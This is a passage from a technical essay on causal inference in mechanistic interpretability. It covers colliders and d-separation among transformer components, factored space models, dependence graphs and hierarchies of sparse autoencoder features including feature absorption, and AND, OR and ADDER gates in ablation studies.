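Now let A and B fire independently, each on half of the prompts, and let the answer be right if either fires. The answer is a collider, a node where two arrows meet (A → answer ← B). The four combinations of A and B are equally common, and three of them give the right answer.

Suppose a researcher who wants to explain the model's right answers drops the prompts it gets wrong. B is active on two thirds of the remaining prompts. When A is silent, B must have produced the right answer, so P(B | A silent) is 1, while P(B | A active) is still 1/2. The correlation between A and B was zero over all the prompts but is −0.5 over those the model gets right, so the selection has created a dependence between two components that neither affect each other nor share a source.

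The size of the error depends on how often the model fails. If A and B each fire with probability p, the correlation among correct prompts is −(1 − p). This would be −0.08 at the 99.3% accuracy that Wang and colleagues report for IOI, and −0.45 at the 79.7% accuracy reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. The IOI heads don't follow such a simple rule, so these values are only a rough guide to the size of the error.

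Ablating A would show that the dependence is spurious, because B's activation would stay the same on every prompt. Keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly would still distort the measured effect of an ablation on the answer. Ablating A turns a right answer into a wrong one on a quarter of all prompts, but on a third of those the model answers correctly. Ablation also can't improve accuracy on these prompts, so a component that causes mistakes would look harmless.

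Geiger and colleagues also model an ablation study as a collider. The prompt and a switch that is 1 when the ablation is on both determine the output. The experimenter sets the switch without regard to the prompt, so a systematic difference between the two settings must be due to the ablation. This no longer holds if the experimenter selects runs by their output. The ablated runs that still succeed will tend to come from easier prompts, so comparing them with all the unaltered runs would understate the ablation's effect. Geiger and colleagues add that ablation can show whether a model uses a concept but not how, since their three-variable model contains no variable for the concept's values.

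### From independence to a graph

Two edges that meet at a node M can form a chain, a fork or a collider, and each produces a different pattern in the data.

| Pattern | Arrows | A and B over all prompts | A and B once M is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → M → B | Dependent | Independent |
| Fork | A ← M → B | Dependent | Independent |
| Collider | A → M ← B | Independent | Dependent |

In the chain, A influences B only through M. Ablating A changes M, which changes B. Screening off is therefore a reason to leave out the direct edge from A to B, but not to conclude that A is irrelevant to B. The IOI circuit has the same structure where previous token heads influence later heads through the induction heads.

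In larger graphs, A and B may be linked by many trails, meaning sequences of edges that one can follow in either direction. A set of fixed variables S blocks a trail in one of two ways:

- The trail contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in S.
- The trail contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in S.

S d-separates A and B if it blocks every trail between them. Under the Markov condition, every d-separation in the graph corresponds to an independence in the data. Statisticians call the converse, that every independence in the data comes from a d-separation, faithfulness. "Causal faithfulness" is a safer name because the condition is unrelated to how well a circuit reproduces a model, which is also called faithfulness.

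Causal faithfulness can fail when influences offset each other. Suppose A and B fire independently, each on half of the prompts, and C fires when exactly one of them does. C's rate is 0.5 whether A is active or silent, so A and C are independent despite the direct edge from A to C. Ablating A changes C on half of the prompts but leaves C's overall rate at 0.5. To notice the connection from the ablation, a researcher has to compare C's state before and after on each prompt.

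Even perfect data on independence usually fit several graphs. The chain A → M → B, the reversed chain A ← M ← B and the fork A ← M → B all imply that A and B are dependent, but independent given M. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Two graphs are in the same class when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two parents have no edge between them. Three variables allow 25 directed graphs without cycles, which fall into 11 classes.

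A transformer's layer order removes the uncertainty about direction. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, notes that d-separation determines which nodes have an edge between them and the direction of some arrows, and that adding the ancestor relation, which records which nodes are upstream of which, determines the whole graph. Layer numbers serve a similar purpose. Three components in different layers can form only 8 graphs, and each implies a different set of conditional independences. If components in layers 2, 5 and 8 are all dependent on each other, the graph is a chain when the layer 5 component screens off the other two from each other, and a fork when the layer 2 component does.

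Layer order also rules out some edges. The name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer, so neither can feed the other. Any dependence between their activations must come from shared sources or from the selection of prompts.

The order of the components can't rule out a shared source that the researcher hasn't measured. A transformer always has at least one candidate, because every component is a function of the same prompt, whereas in medicine or economics a hidden common cause is only a possibility. When A comes before B, a dependence between them could mean that A feeds B, that A and B respond to the same property of the text, or that both are true.

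Dependence that remains after conditioning implies a connection if the researcher has fixed every source that A and B share, has not selected on anything downstream of them, and has enough prompts to rule out chance. But A and B share the entire prompt, and if the researcher fixes it, neither varies, so there is no correlation to measure. The method needs variation in A that can affect B only through A, which an ablation supplies directly.

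### When one component determines another

Exact copying is the clearest case of this difficulty. Suppose that A is active on half of the prompts, B copies A, and C copies B, so the computational graph is A → B → C. The three components always agree. Once we know B's state, learning A's state tells us nothing more about C, so B screens off A from C, as it should in a chain. For the same reason, A also screens off B from C, even though B feeds C directly.

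No graph can satisfy both conditions here. Under causal faithfulness, two components with an edge between them stay dependent whatever else the researcher fixes. B and C become independent once A is fixed, so they can't have an edge. The same is true of A and C once B is fixed, and of A and B once C is fixed. The graph therefore has no edges. Under the Markov condition, that would mean A, B and C are all independent, but they always agree.

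Interventions distinguish the cases. Ablating B deactivates C but doesn't affect A, while ablating A deactivates both B and C. If the researcher ablates A but restores B to its original value, C is active again, so A must influence C through B. No statistical method could infer this from the recorded data, because A and B have the same value on every recorded prompt.

A directed graph over a deterministic network's activations can be causally faithful. The fork in the earlier example is faithful because Z alone doesn't determine A or B. Unmeasured details of the prompt provide the variation that random noise provides in other sciences. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post on choosing between circuits, argues that because every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below, no directed graph over a network's activations can be causally faithful. This is too strong as a general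 rule. Determinism becomes a problem when some of the measured variables exactly determine others, which is unlikely for a handful of heads but certain for a graph that includes a component along with everything it reads.

Near-copies cause a milder version of the problem. If B differs from A on 1% of prompts, only about 20 prompts in a sample of 2,048 can help show which of the two feeds C. An estimate based on so few prompts is unreliable, and those prompts may be unusual in other ways.

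Researchers have tried several repairs to the theory. An older one, D-separation (with a capital D), marks some nodes as deterministic functions of their parents, so that fixing the parents of such a node counts as fixing the node. In the copying example, fixing A also fixes B, so the theory correctly predicts that A screens off B from C. D-separation doesn't predict that C also screens off A from B, which happens only because copying is reversible.

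*Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (2025) expresses determinism as an independence statement. Y is a function of X exactly when Y is independent of itself given X, because a variable can be independent of itself only if it has no variation left once X is known. The usual axioms for independence in graphs don't allow such statements, and Bayesian networks, the standard graphs for probabilistic dependence, can't represent them.

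### Factored space models

Factored space models start from independent sources of variation, called factors, instead of a graph. A point in the space assigns a value to every factor, and every variable of interest is a function of that point, so a variable that is fully determined by others needs no special treatment.

Mayer develops the general theory, which also covers variables with infinitely many values. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if they are independent given Z under every probability distribution that keeps the sources U₁, U₂, … independent and gives zero probability to events that had zero probability under the original distribution. This excludes independence that holds only because particular numbers happen to cancel.

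Checking every distribution would be impossible, so Mayer uses an object called the history. Without conditioning, the history of X is the smallest set of sources that determines X. Once Z is known, the history of X contains the sources that can still affect X and any others that Z's value has tied to them. X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when their histories given Z share no sources. Mayer explains in a July 2025 LessWrong post, *A Theory of Structural Independence*, that this result plays the same role for independent sources that d-separation plays for graphs.

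The examples above show how it works:

- In the fork, Z depends on U₁, A on U₁ and U₂, and B on U₁ and U₃. The histories of A and B share U₁, so they are dependent. Once Z is known, only U₂ is left for A and U₃ for B, and the two become independent.
- In the collider, A depends only on U₁ and B only on U₂, so they start out independent. Knowing that the answer is right rules out the one combination in which both are silent. This ties the sources together, so both histories now contain U₁ and U₂. Knowing that the answer is wrong fixes A and B completely and leaves both histories empty.
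- In the copying example, A, B and C all depend on U₁ alone. Fixing any one of them empties the histories of the other two, so each screens off the others, and no contradiction arises.

The theory thus describes the copying example correctly, but it can't reconstruct the chain because A, B and C have identical histories. Determining which component came first and which one feeds C still requires the layer order and interventions.

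In less symmetrical cases, histories can reveal a direction. Mayer's one example of causal discovery is a toy case with two variables, V₁ and V₂, and a third variable, Z. If V₁ and Z are structurally independent, V₁ must be upstream of V₂ in any causal model that fits. In a similar example, V₁ is active on 20% of prompts, V₂ copies it except for random errors on 10%, and Z records whether the two disagree. The probability of disagreement is 10% whether or not V₁ is active, but it is 31% when V₂ is active and 3% when V₂ is silent. If V₂ came first, the independence of Z and V₁ would be a numerical coincidence. The result is elegant but adds little for a transformer, where the layer numbers already give the direction.

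Applying the theory to a language model would also require independent sources, and ordinary text has no predefined set of them. Generated prompts are more promising. In the IOI prompts, the template, the pair of names, the place and the object could each serve as a source, and a component's history would be the list of sources it responds to. But two heads that respond to the same pair of names would have overlapping histories whether or not one feeds the other.

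So far this remains a proposal. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* recommends factored space models as a way to handle determinism but doesn't apply them to its own circuits. The theory grew from Scott Garrabrant's 2021 work, *Finite Factored Sets*, whose LessWrong index page listed 29 posts in July 2026. Most of them cover theory or toy examples, one from 2023 is about learning causal representations, and no title mentions an application to a trained network. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) finds that small transformers tend to divide their activations into separate parts early in training. This isn't an application of the theory, but those parts might one day be candidates for the factors, though the paper concludes that finding them without supervision will take new tools.

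## What do conditional probabilities over activations recover?

Researchers have used recorded activations, without ablations, to draw graphs and trees of features. The graphs connect SAE features that stay dependent after conditioning, and the trees place a specific feature such as "Monday" under a general one such as "time".

### Dependence graphs over SAE features

A graph built from correlations alone has too many edges. If X and Y each have a correlation of 0.8 with Z and nothing else in common, they have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, so a correlation graph joins all three. The usual remedy is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. As *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) explains, a zero entry for two variables means they have no linear dependence once all other variables are fixed. Here the entry for X and Y is zero, so only their edges to Z remain.

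An SAE can have more than 100,000 features, too many to estimate the whole matrix reliably from a limited sample. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006) showed that one can run a separate regression for each variable instead. For feature i, with activation xᵢ, the regression chooses the coefficients β that minimise

average of (xᵢ − Σ βⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

where j runs over the other features. The λ term is the LASSO penalty, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The features whose coefficients survive become the neighbours of feature i. This procedure, nodewise LASSO, recovers the right graph given enough data if the variables follow a joint normal distribution and the true graph is sparse.

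*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a paper listed for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the procedure to Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. A proof-of-concept run of the same kind of pipeline covered layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, with an SAE of about 131,000 features and random samples of web text. It had five steps:

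1. For each feature, find the other features whose activations correlate with it and keep the strongest as candidates.
2. Run a LASSO regression of the feature on its candidates.
3. Draw an edge only if each of the two features selects the other.
4. Repeat the process on 30 random samples, and on a copy of each sample in which every feature's activations have been shuffled separately.
5. Keep the edges that recur more often than the shuffled copies would lead one to expect.

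Shuffling preserves how often and how strongly each feature fires but removes any relation between features, so the edges that still appear are due to chance.

| Samples in which an edge appears | Edges found | Edges expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

Nearly all the edges that appear in at least one sample could be noise, but requiring an edge to appear in at least two of the 30 samples reduces the expected share of false edges to 3.5%. The 57,047 edges that pass this test connect about one in 150,000 of the possible pairs. Only 9% of them appear in 10 or more samples, so the estimator detects the dependence unreliably, even though it is probably real in most cases.

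The 302 edges that appear every time connect 227 features. Many of these features form tiny groups of near-duplicates that point in almost the same direction. Four of the other groups have between five and nine features each and correspond to recognisable bits of grammar: possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", "has been", and "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb. The largest group, with 98 features, is more mixed. Some of its parts have a clear theme, such as the number 2 used as a prefix, while others combine legal language, code and technical jargon. Among the 302 edges, strength is only weakly related to how similar the two connected features' directions are.

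These results depend heavily on the screening step. If two features are dependent only when a third is fixed, as in a collider, screening removes the pair before the regression runs. The graph can therefore contain only a subset of the edges in the correlation graph.

SAE activations are also far from normally distributed. In this run, about 134 features were active on a typical token, so the average feature was zero 99.9% of the time. With such data, a linear regression can leave two features connected even when they are conditionally independent. Suppose one feature detects quotation, another detects italics, and features A and B each fire, with independent errors, on text that is quoted or italic. Given the first two features, A and B are independent. But a linear regression can't represent "or". If half the text is quoted and half is italic, independently, its best prediction for text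 that is both is 1.25 instead of 1. The same error affects A and B, which makes them look connected.

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* screens candidates by the tokens on which they are active, and compares graphs from web text with graphs from biology text. It finds stable, modular graphs that share some but not all of their structure across the two collections, and reports that neither raw correlations nor similar directions explain them well. This is decent evidence that the SAE's features have some organisation and aren't just a list. But shuffled data can't separate the model's organisation from that of the text, because English puts "has" before "been" regardless of how the model processes them.

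The edges within one layer also can't be computational edges. The SAE computes all the layer 10 features in parallel from the same activation vector, so no feature feeds another, just as no head feeds another in the same layer. The dependence between features may come from how the SAE divides up that vector, as well as from shared sources and the choice of text. A graph across layers could include computational edges, but building one would require accounting for what the residual stream carries forward.

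### Activation coverage

A tree of features needs a direction as well as a dependence. Most methods for finding one assume that a specific feature should fire only when the general feature above it does. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call this condition activation coverage and write it as a ratio:

coverage = (tokens where parent and child both fire) / (tokens where the child fires)

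P(parent active | child active) is the co-activation rate from the previous section. It equals 1 for a perfect hierarchy, but researchers accept pairs above a chosen threshold. The reverse probability, P(child active | parent active), can be low, because most mentions of time aren't about Monday.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) uses similar measures, called necessity and sufficiency, for features in adjacent layers. If two earlier features each fire on 99% of the tokens where a later feature fires, both fire on at least 98% of them. The paper looks for later features with a few such neighbours and treats the result as an approximate logic gate. However, an AND gate also requires the later feature to fire whenever both earlier ones do, which high necessity doesn't guarantee.

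Cao and colleagues give two examples of unrelated pairs with perfect coverage, both from SAEs trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. In the first, the parent is feature 3098, which fires on 20% of tokens and has no recognisable meaning. Its direction is close to the one along which the model's activations vary most. Most features with a recognisable meaning fire only when feature 3098 does, so coverage would make it the parent of much of the dictionary.

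The other example is feature 1343, which fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Coverage gives it three children. Two are specialised time features, including one for "Monday", but the third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent is only weakly active on those words, but the formula counts all activations above zero equally.

Both examples come from Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, which forces some pairs to have perfect coverage, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in other SAEs. A similar case occurs in a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size without this constraint. One of its features has two children with coverage of at least 0.98, but only one of them is related to it. The paper names one child as the related one in the text and the other in the caption.

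### Tree SAE and the hierarchical SAE

To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues add a reconstruction condition, which uses the features' decoder directions, the ones that the SAE sums to rebuild an activation. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires, and take the probe's direction d\* as the true direction of the child's concept. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the score is the smaller of two cosine similarities:

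score = min(d\* · d_child, d\* · d_parent)

If the parent and child directions are at right angles and d\* is 0.6 times the parent plus 0.8 times the child, the score is 0.6. If the parent contributes nothing to d\*, the score is 0 regardless of coverage. The political feature scores far below the two time features.

The reconstruction condition doesn't work alone either. For the "Monday" feature, a feature for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" is better aligned with the probe than the time feature is, so coverage is needed to reject it as the parent. The "true" direction also comes from the child's own firing pattern, so if the child feature misses some cases of its concept, the probe is trained on the same mistakes.

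The Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. Each feature below the top level has an assigned parent, and a gate sets the feature to zero whenever its parent is zero. The training loss also requires the upper levels alone to reconstruct the activation, which pushes the parent's direction towards the concepts of its children. Every few thousand steps, the algorithm moves inactive children to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

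In the main comparison, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from each SAE of about 24,000 features. They counted a pair as hierarchical if both of its decoder directions were among the five best aligned with the probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than the Top-k, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs. Features with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases instead of duplicating each other.

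Perfect coverage in a Tree SAE isn't evidence about GPT-2, because the gate guarantees it on any data. The reconstruction test is more informative because assigned pairs can fail it, and some do, but the training loss was designed to encourage them to pass. A fairer test of whether the hierarchy is a property of GPT-2 would measure something the training didn't aim for, such as how removing a parent affects later layers.

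*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) took a softer approach in February, three months before *Tree SAE*. Its hierarchical SAE (HSAE) has four SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 features, trained together on the same layer. Each feature in a larger dictionary gets the most similar feature in the next smaller one as its parent, except for the 20% with the weakest matches, which get none. The loss encourages a parent's contribution to equal the sum of its children's, and training sometimes swaps one for the other. No gate forces the parent to fire, so coverage still has to be measured.

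The baseline uses four SAEs trained separately, with parents assigned afterwards in the same way.

| Model and layer | P(parent given child), HSAE | Same, baseline | P(child given parent), HSAE | Same, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.752 | 0.651 | 0.403 | 0.331 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 0.769 | 0.662 | 0.432 | 0.343 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.800 | 0.729 | 0.461 | 0.395 |
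| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.347 | 0.309 | 0.197 | 0.179 |

Joint training improves every figure, but at layer 13 a child still fires without its parent 23% of the time. In Qwen3-4B it does so 65% of the time, which is hard to call a hierarchy if a parent should fire whenever its child does. Luo and colleagues conclude that the method works across models, and it beats the baseline in both. They also had a language model judge 5,000 pairs from example texts, and it found a parent–child relationship more often for HSAE than for the baseline.

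Luo and colleagues leave open whether the remaining exceptions come from their method or from activations that aren't hierarchical. This is difficult to determine from coverage alone because of a known defect of SAEs.

### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that an SAE can break up a hierarchy that exists in the data. Their toy model has four properties, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional space. The parent property is present 25% of the time. The child is present 5% of the time, and only when the parent is. After training on sums of these directions, the SAE has a parent feature that fires only when the child is absent. Its child feature fires whenever the child property is present, and the decoder for that feature adds both the parent and child directions. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*.

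| | Properties in the data | Features in the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 0.05 | 0 |
| Parent only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Child only | 0 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.75 | 0.75 |

P(parent | child) is 0.05/0.05 = 1 for the properties and 0/0.05 = 0 for the features. The correlation between parent and child is 0.40 for the properties and −0.11 for the features. A researcher who saw only the SAE's activations would conclude that parent and child exclude each other, although the child property always implies the parent property.

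Absorption happens because the training loss rewards sparsity. Two features that represent the two properties separately, each active at strength 1, have a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of their directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the data contain any true features. It derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet, and a strict hierarchy violates them because the data contain no examples of the child without the parent. Real SAEs don't fit this result as neatly. Cao and colleagues found a parent feature with five related children in an ordinary Top-k SAE, all with coverage above 0.98.

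Chanin and colleagues' main example in a language model comes from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, but it doesn't fire on " short". Feature 1085, which detects the word "short", fires instead. Its direction is only a fifth as similar as feature 6510's to a probe for "starts with S", but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction to the residual stream.

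They used ablation to check that the model relies on this. On a prompt that asks for the first letter of "short", ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect of any feature on the correct answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" direction from feature 1085 before ablating it. So the model uses the parent property on this token even though the parent feature's activation is zero.

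Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it only counts cases where the parent feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature has a much larger ablation effect than the rest. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then moved the first-letter information to a later token, so ablating features at the original token has little effect.

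HSAE reduces absorption even though it wasn't designed to. On a standard test, the absorbed fraction in its largest dictionary was 7.8%, compared with 15.6% for a separately trained SAE. This makes sense because a parent and its child are in different dictionaries and don't compete to explain the same activation. But the parent can still fail to activate when another feature in its own dictionary absorbs it. A coverage of 0.77 could therefore mean that 23% of the child's uses fall outside the parent concept, or that the hierarchy is perfect but the parent feature fails to activate in those cases.

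Other SAE errors create relationships that aren't in the data. The blog post *Broken Latents* describes a toy model in which an SAE with eight features was trained on four independent properties, each present 20% of the time. The SAE used some of its spare capacity for a feature that fires when two of the properties occur together, and the individual features for those two don't fire in that case. These two features therefore have a correlation of −0.19, even though the properties are independent. The post also reports that an SAE with a single feature mixed the parent with its children. This is a reason for caution about Matryoshka SAEs, where small dictionaries are supposed to isolate general concepts.

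Controlled text can help separate these errors from patterns in the language. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) generates sentences from a grammar with four labelled properties (voice, tense, sentiment and domain) and varies how strongly they correlate. If the dependence between two features changes with the correlation in the text, some of that dependence comes from the text.

### Concept trees and computational branches

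In a concept tree, an arrow from "time" to "Monday" means that every Monday token is also a time token, whereas an arrow in a circuit means that one component's output affects another. A model might compute a general time feature first and use it to compute the Monday feature. It might instead have separate detectors for "Monday", "today" and "morning" in an early layer and combine them into a general time feature later, in which case the circuit's arrow runs from "Monday" to "time", opposite to the concept tree's. It could also compute both features separately from the same earlier components. If there is no absorption, P(time | Monday) is 1 in all three cases.

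Ablations on tokens where both features fire would distinguish them:

| Computation in the model | Effect of removing "time" | Effect of removing "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| "Time" feeds "Monday" | "Monday" weakens | None on "time" |
| "Monday" feeds "time" | None on "Monday" | "Time" weakens |
| Both read the same sources | None on "Monday" | None on "time" |

These tests need features from different layers. Within a layer, editing one feature and rerunning the SAE could change another because their directions overlap, but that change would come only from the SAE. In a Tree SAE, removing a parent before the gate also switches off its children, whatever happens in the language model.

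Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, extends the earlier caution about probes to single SAE features, which may correlate well with a known property but play no causal role. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, by Deng, Hu and colleagues, uses co-activation to find groups of features for concepts such as countries and relations such as "capital city", then tests their causal role by intervening on them. Ablating a group changes the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying it makes the model answer as if the prompt had mentioned a different country or relation. Amplifying a country group and a relation group together makes the model answer as if both were different. This shows that co-activation can pick out groups that affect the output, but it doesn't test whether one feature in a group feeds another.

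An experimenter could test a single edge, such as one from a "Monday" feature in a layer 6 SAE to a "time" feature in a layer 10 SAE. On tokens where both are active, the experimenter subtracts the "Monday" feature's contribution from the residual stream, leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and runs the later layers. If this weakens "time" more than removing an unrelated feature of similar strength does, "Monday" affects "time". If absorption has left "Monday" inactive, subtracting its contribution does nothing, and the experimenter has to remove its direction from the stream instead, for example with a probe.

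Even a clear effect might only mean that the stream carried the same direction from layer 6 to layer 10 without any head or MLP block using it. Path patching can test for this by removing the direction from one component's input while leaving it in the stream. If "time" still weakens, that component is part of the connection. The connection belongs to the circuit for a particular behaviour if changing it also changes the answer. Co-activation is still useful for choosing which pairs to test, including pairs where one component might back up the other.

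## What patterns do joined branches leave in ablation results?

When two branches meet at a component, an experimenter can ablate one, the other, or both. Comparing the three results gives evidence about how the component combines its inputs, which neither single ablation can provide.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Some of the researchers behind *Skill Path* had earlier sorted these meeting points into three types of gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, define them for two or more senders that feed one receiver. With senders A and B and receiver C:

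- In an AND gate, C is active only when A and B both are.
- In an OR gate, C is active when at least one of them is.
- In an ADDER gate, C's activation is the sum of separate contributions from A and B.

A transformer adds its components' outputs, so AND and OR behaviour has to come from a nonlinear step after the addition. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy transformer in which an activation function m acts on x, the sum of two heads' outputs. They build m from ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and turns all others into zero. Suppose each head outputs 1. With m(x) = ReLU(x − 1), one head alone gives m = 0 and both give m = 1, which is an AND gate. With m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), one head alone gives m = 1 and the second adds nothing, which is an OR gate. With m(x) = ReLU(x), each head adds 1 to m, which is an ADDER.

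If C feeds the output directly, the damage from each ablation is:

| Gate | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The pairwise interaction in the last column is the joint damage minus the two single damages. It also equals B's conditional effect once A is removed, minus B's effect in the intact model. Removing A makes B useless in an AND gate but essential in an OR gate.

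The same comparison works for larger sets of components. On IOI, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers together lowered the margin by 0.28, close to the 0.30 expected from summing their individual effects, as in an ADDER. Removing the name movers and their eight backups together lowered it by 1.30 instead of the expected 0.67, a pattern closer to an OR.

Researchers confusingly apply the word "redundancy" to both signs. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on a transformer that classifies particle jets, uses the formula above and labels negative values redundancy, on the grounds that the two ablations destroy some of the same thing. But with this formula, two interchangeable components, which most people would call redundant, give a positive value. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) reverse the sign in *The Representational Limit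 of Scalar Interactions*, so their negative values do correspond to an OR gate. They also prove that standard pair scores can be zero when three components matter only in combination.

Some results fit none of the gates. For one pair of heads in the jet model, the damages from removing each head alone add up to 2.244, but removing both causes damage of 0.732. Removing at least one of them alone must therefore cause damage of 1.122 or more, and also removing the other undoes part of that damage. Perhaps the two heads' outputs partly cancel, so either one alone distorts the result.

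The choice of metric can also create an interaction, because accuracy is bounded and the logit margin is not. If removing either of two independent branches lowers accuracy by 70 percentage points, removing both can't lower it by 140, so the interaction is negative even though the branches' contributions add.

### Noising, denoising and the missing branches

Noising one branch of an OR gate does nothing, because the other branch is still clean and keeps C active. A researcher who noises the branches one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Denoising starts with both branches corrupted and C inactive, so restoring either one activates C, and the researcher detects both. For an AND gate, noising either branch deactivates C, but denoising only one can't reactivate it, so only noising detects the branches. Both procedures detect the branches of an ADDER.

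How much a search misses also depends on its method. Chen and colleagues compare three:

- ACDC, under noising, keeps only the last OR branch it tests, for the reason given earlier.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge while all the others stay as they are. In the toy OR gate, m is flat at x = 2, so in the clean run both branches get an estimate of zero.
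- Edge Pruning trains a mask that reproduces the model's output with as few edges as possible. It needs one OR branch to do this, and has no reason to keep another.

EAP-IG, a variant of EAP, averages the gradient over a series of steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. If both heads' outputs in the toy model rise steadily from 0 to 1, every AND and OR branch gets an estimate of 0.5. EAP-IG would therefore detect both types of branch but couldn't distinguish them.

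Chen and colleagues run each search once with noising and once with denoising. They classify an edge as AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. They combine the scores from the two searches to build a single circuit.

In a check on GPT-2 small using the IOI task, removing two AND edges into the same receiver did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage. Removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. The small effect of removing a single OR edge is partly built in, because an edge gets that label only if the noising search left it out. The results for pairs are better evidence because the classification didn't use them.

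The gates found on IOI also make sense given what the heads do. AND gates mostly combined heads from different groups, such as a duplicate token head and a previous token head feeding an induction head. OR gates mostly combined heads from the same group, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

### Gate counts and circuit quality

This classification works only if the two searches are equally strict. If the noising circuit has 100 edges and the denoising circuit has 60, at least 40 of the noising circuit's edges are missing from the denoising circuit. All of the missing edges count as AND edges, even if they are ADDER edges with slightly lower scores. Chen and colleagues call this misalignment. They tested denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges against a noising circuit of 100, found the errors acceptable when the sizes were about equal, and used roughly equal sizes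 from then on.

However, when two circuits have the same number of edges, the number found only in the first equals the number found only in the second, so the classification gives equal numbers of AND and OR edges regardless of how the model works. This may partly explain why ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the two. ACDC also found about as many ADDER edges, whereas EAP found relatively few OR edges and Edge Pruning found few AND or OR edges. These proportions seem to reflect the search method at least as much as GPT-2. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output under all three methods.

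The theory predicts that the smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge, but only one edge from each OR gate. Chen and colleagues measure completeness by how badly the model performs after the circuit is removed. The theory predicts that the smallest complete circuit by this measure needs every OR and ADDER edge, but only one edge from each AND gate, since losing one edge disables the gate.

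The tests covered IOI, the greater-than task and a grammatical agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. As predicted, removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the gap was largest for EAP. Combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. At 1,000 edges on IOI, two noising circuits from Edge Pruning differed by about 90 more edges on average than two combined circuits did.

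The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, except with EAP, where they were clearly more faithful. Denoising alone produced less faithful circuits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a general gain in faithfulness, their method has mainly theoretical value. *CLUE* (2025) and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) have since used the same gates to study unlearning and post-training.

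The analysis also assumes that each receiver feeds the output directly. Suppose instead that C₁ needs A or B, C₂ needs D or E, and the answer needs both C₁ and C₂. Noising any one of the four senders doesn't change the answer, because its partner still works. Denoising any one of them doesn't restore the answer, because the other receiver is still off. Testing edges one at a time would reveal the AND gate at the output but none of the four branches behind it.

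### Failure overlap

For four arrangements, the table gives the share of answers each ablation breaks and the failure overlap, P(ablating B breaks the answer | ablating A breaks it).

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Failure overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → B → answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of two parallel branches | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR, both branches active on every prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 | Undefined |
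| Two routes, half of the prompts using each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The chain and the AND gate have identical rows, so the joint ablation and the interaction can't separate them either. The experimenter can tell them apart by ablating A and checking B, whose activation changes in the chain but not in the AND gate. Restoring B's original value while A is still ablated corrects the answer only in the chain. Denoising also distinguishes them, since restoring either component is enough in a chain, while an AND gate needs both. If A feeds B and also reaches the answer by another path, path patching can measure how much of A's effect goes through B.

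Results on real heads contain the same ambiguity. Aghilar and colleagues tested every combination of ten IOI heads. They gave each pair a synergy score, which is positive in an AND gate or a chain, and a redundancy score, which is positive in an OR gate. Each score is the largest value found over all settings of the other eight heads.

| Pair of groups | Position in the 2022 circuit | Synergy | Redundancy |
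|---|---|---|---|
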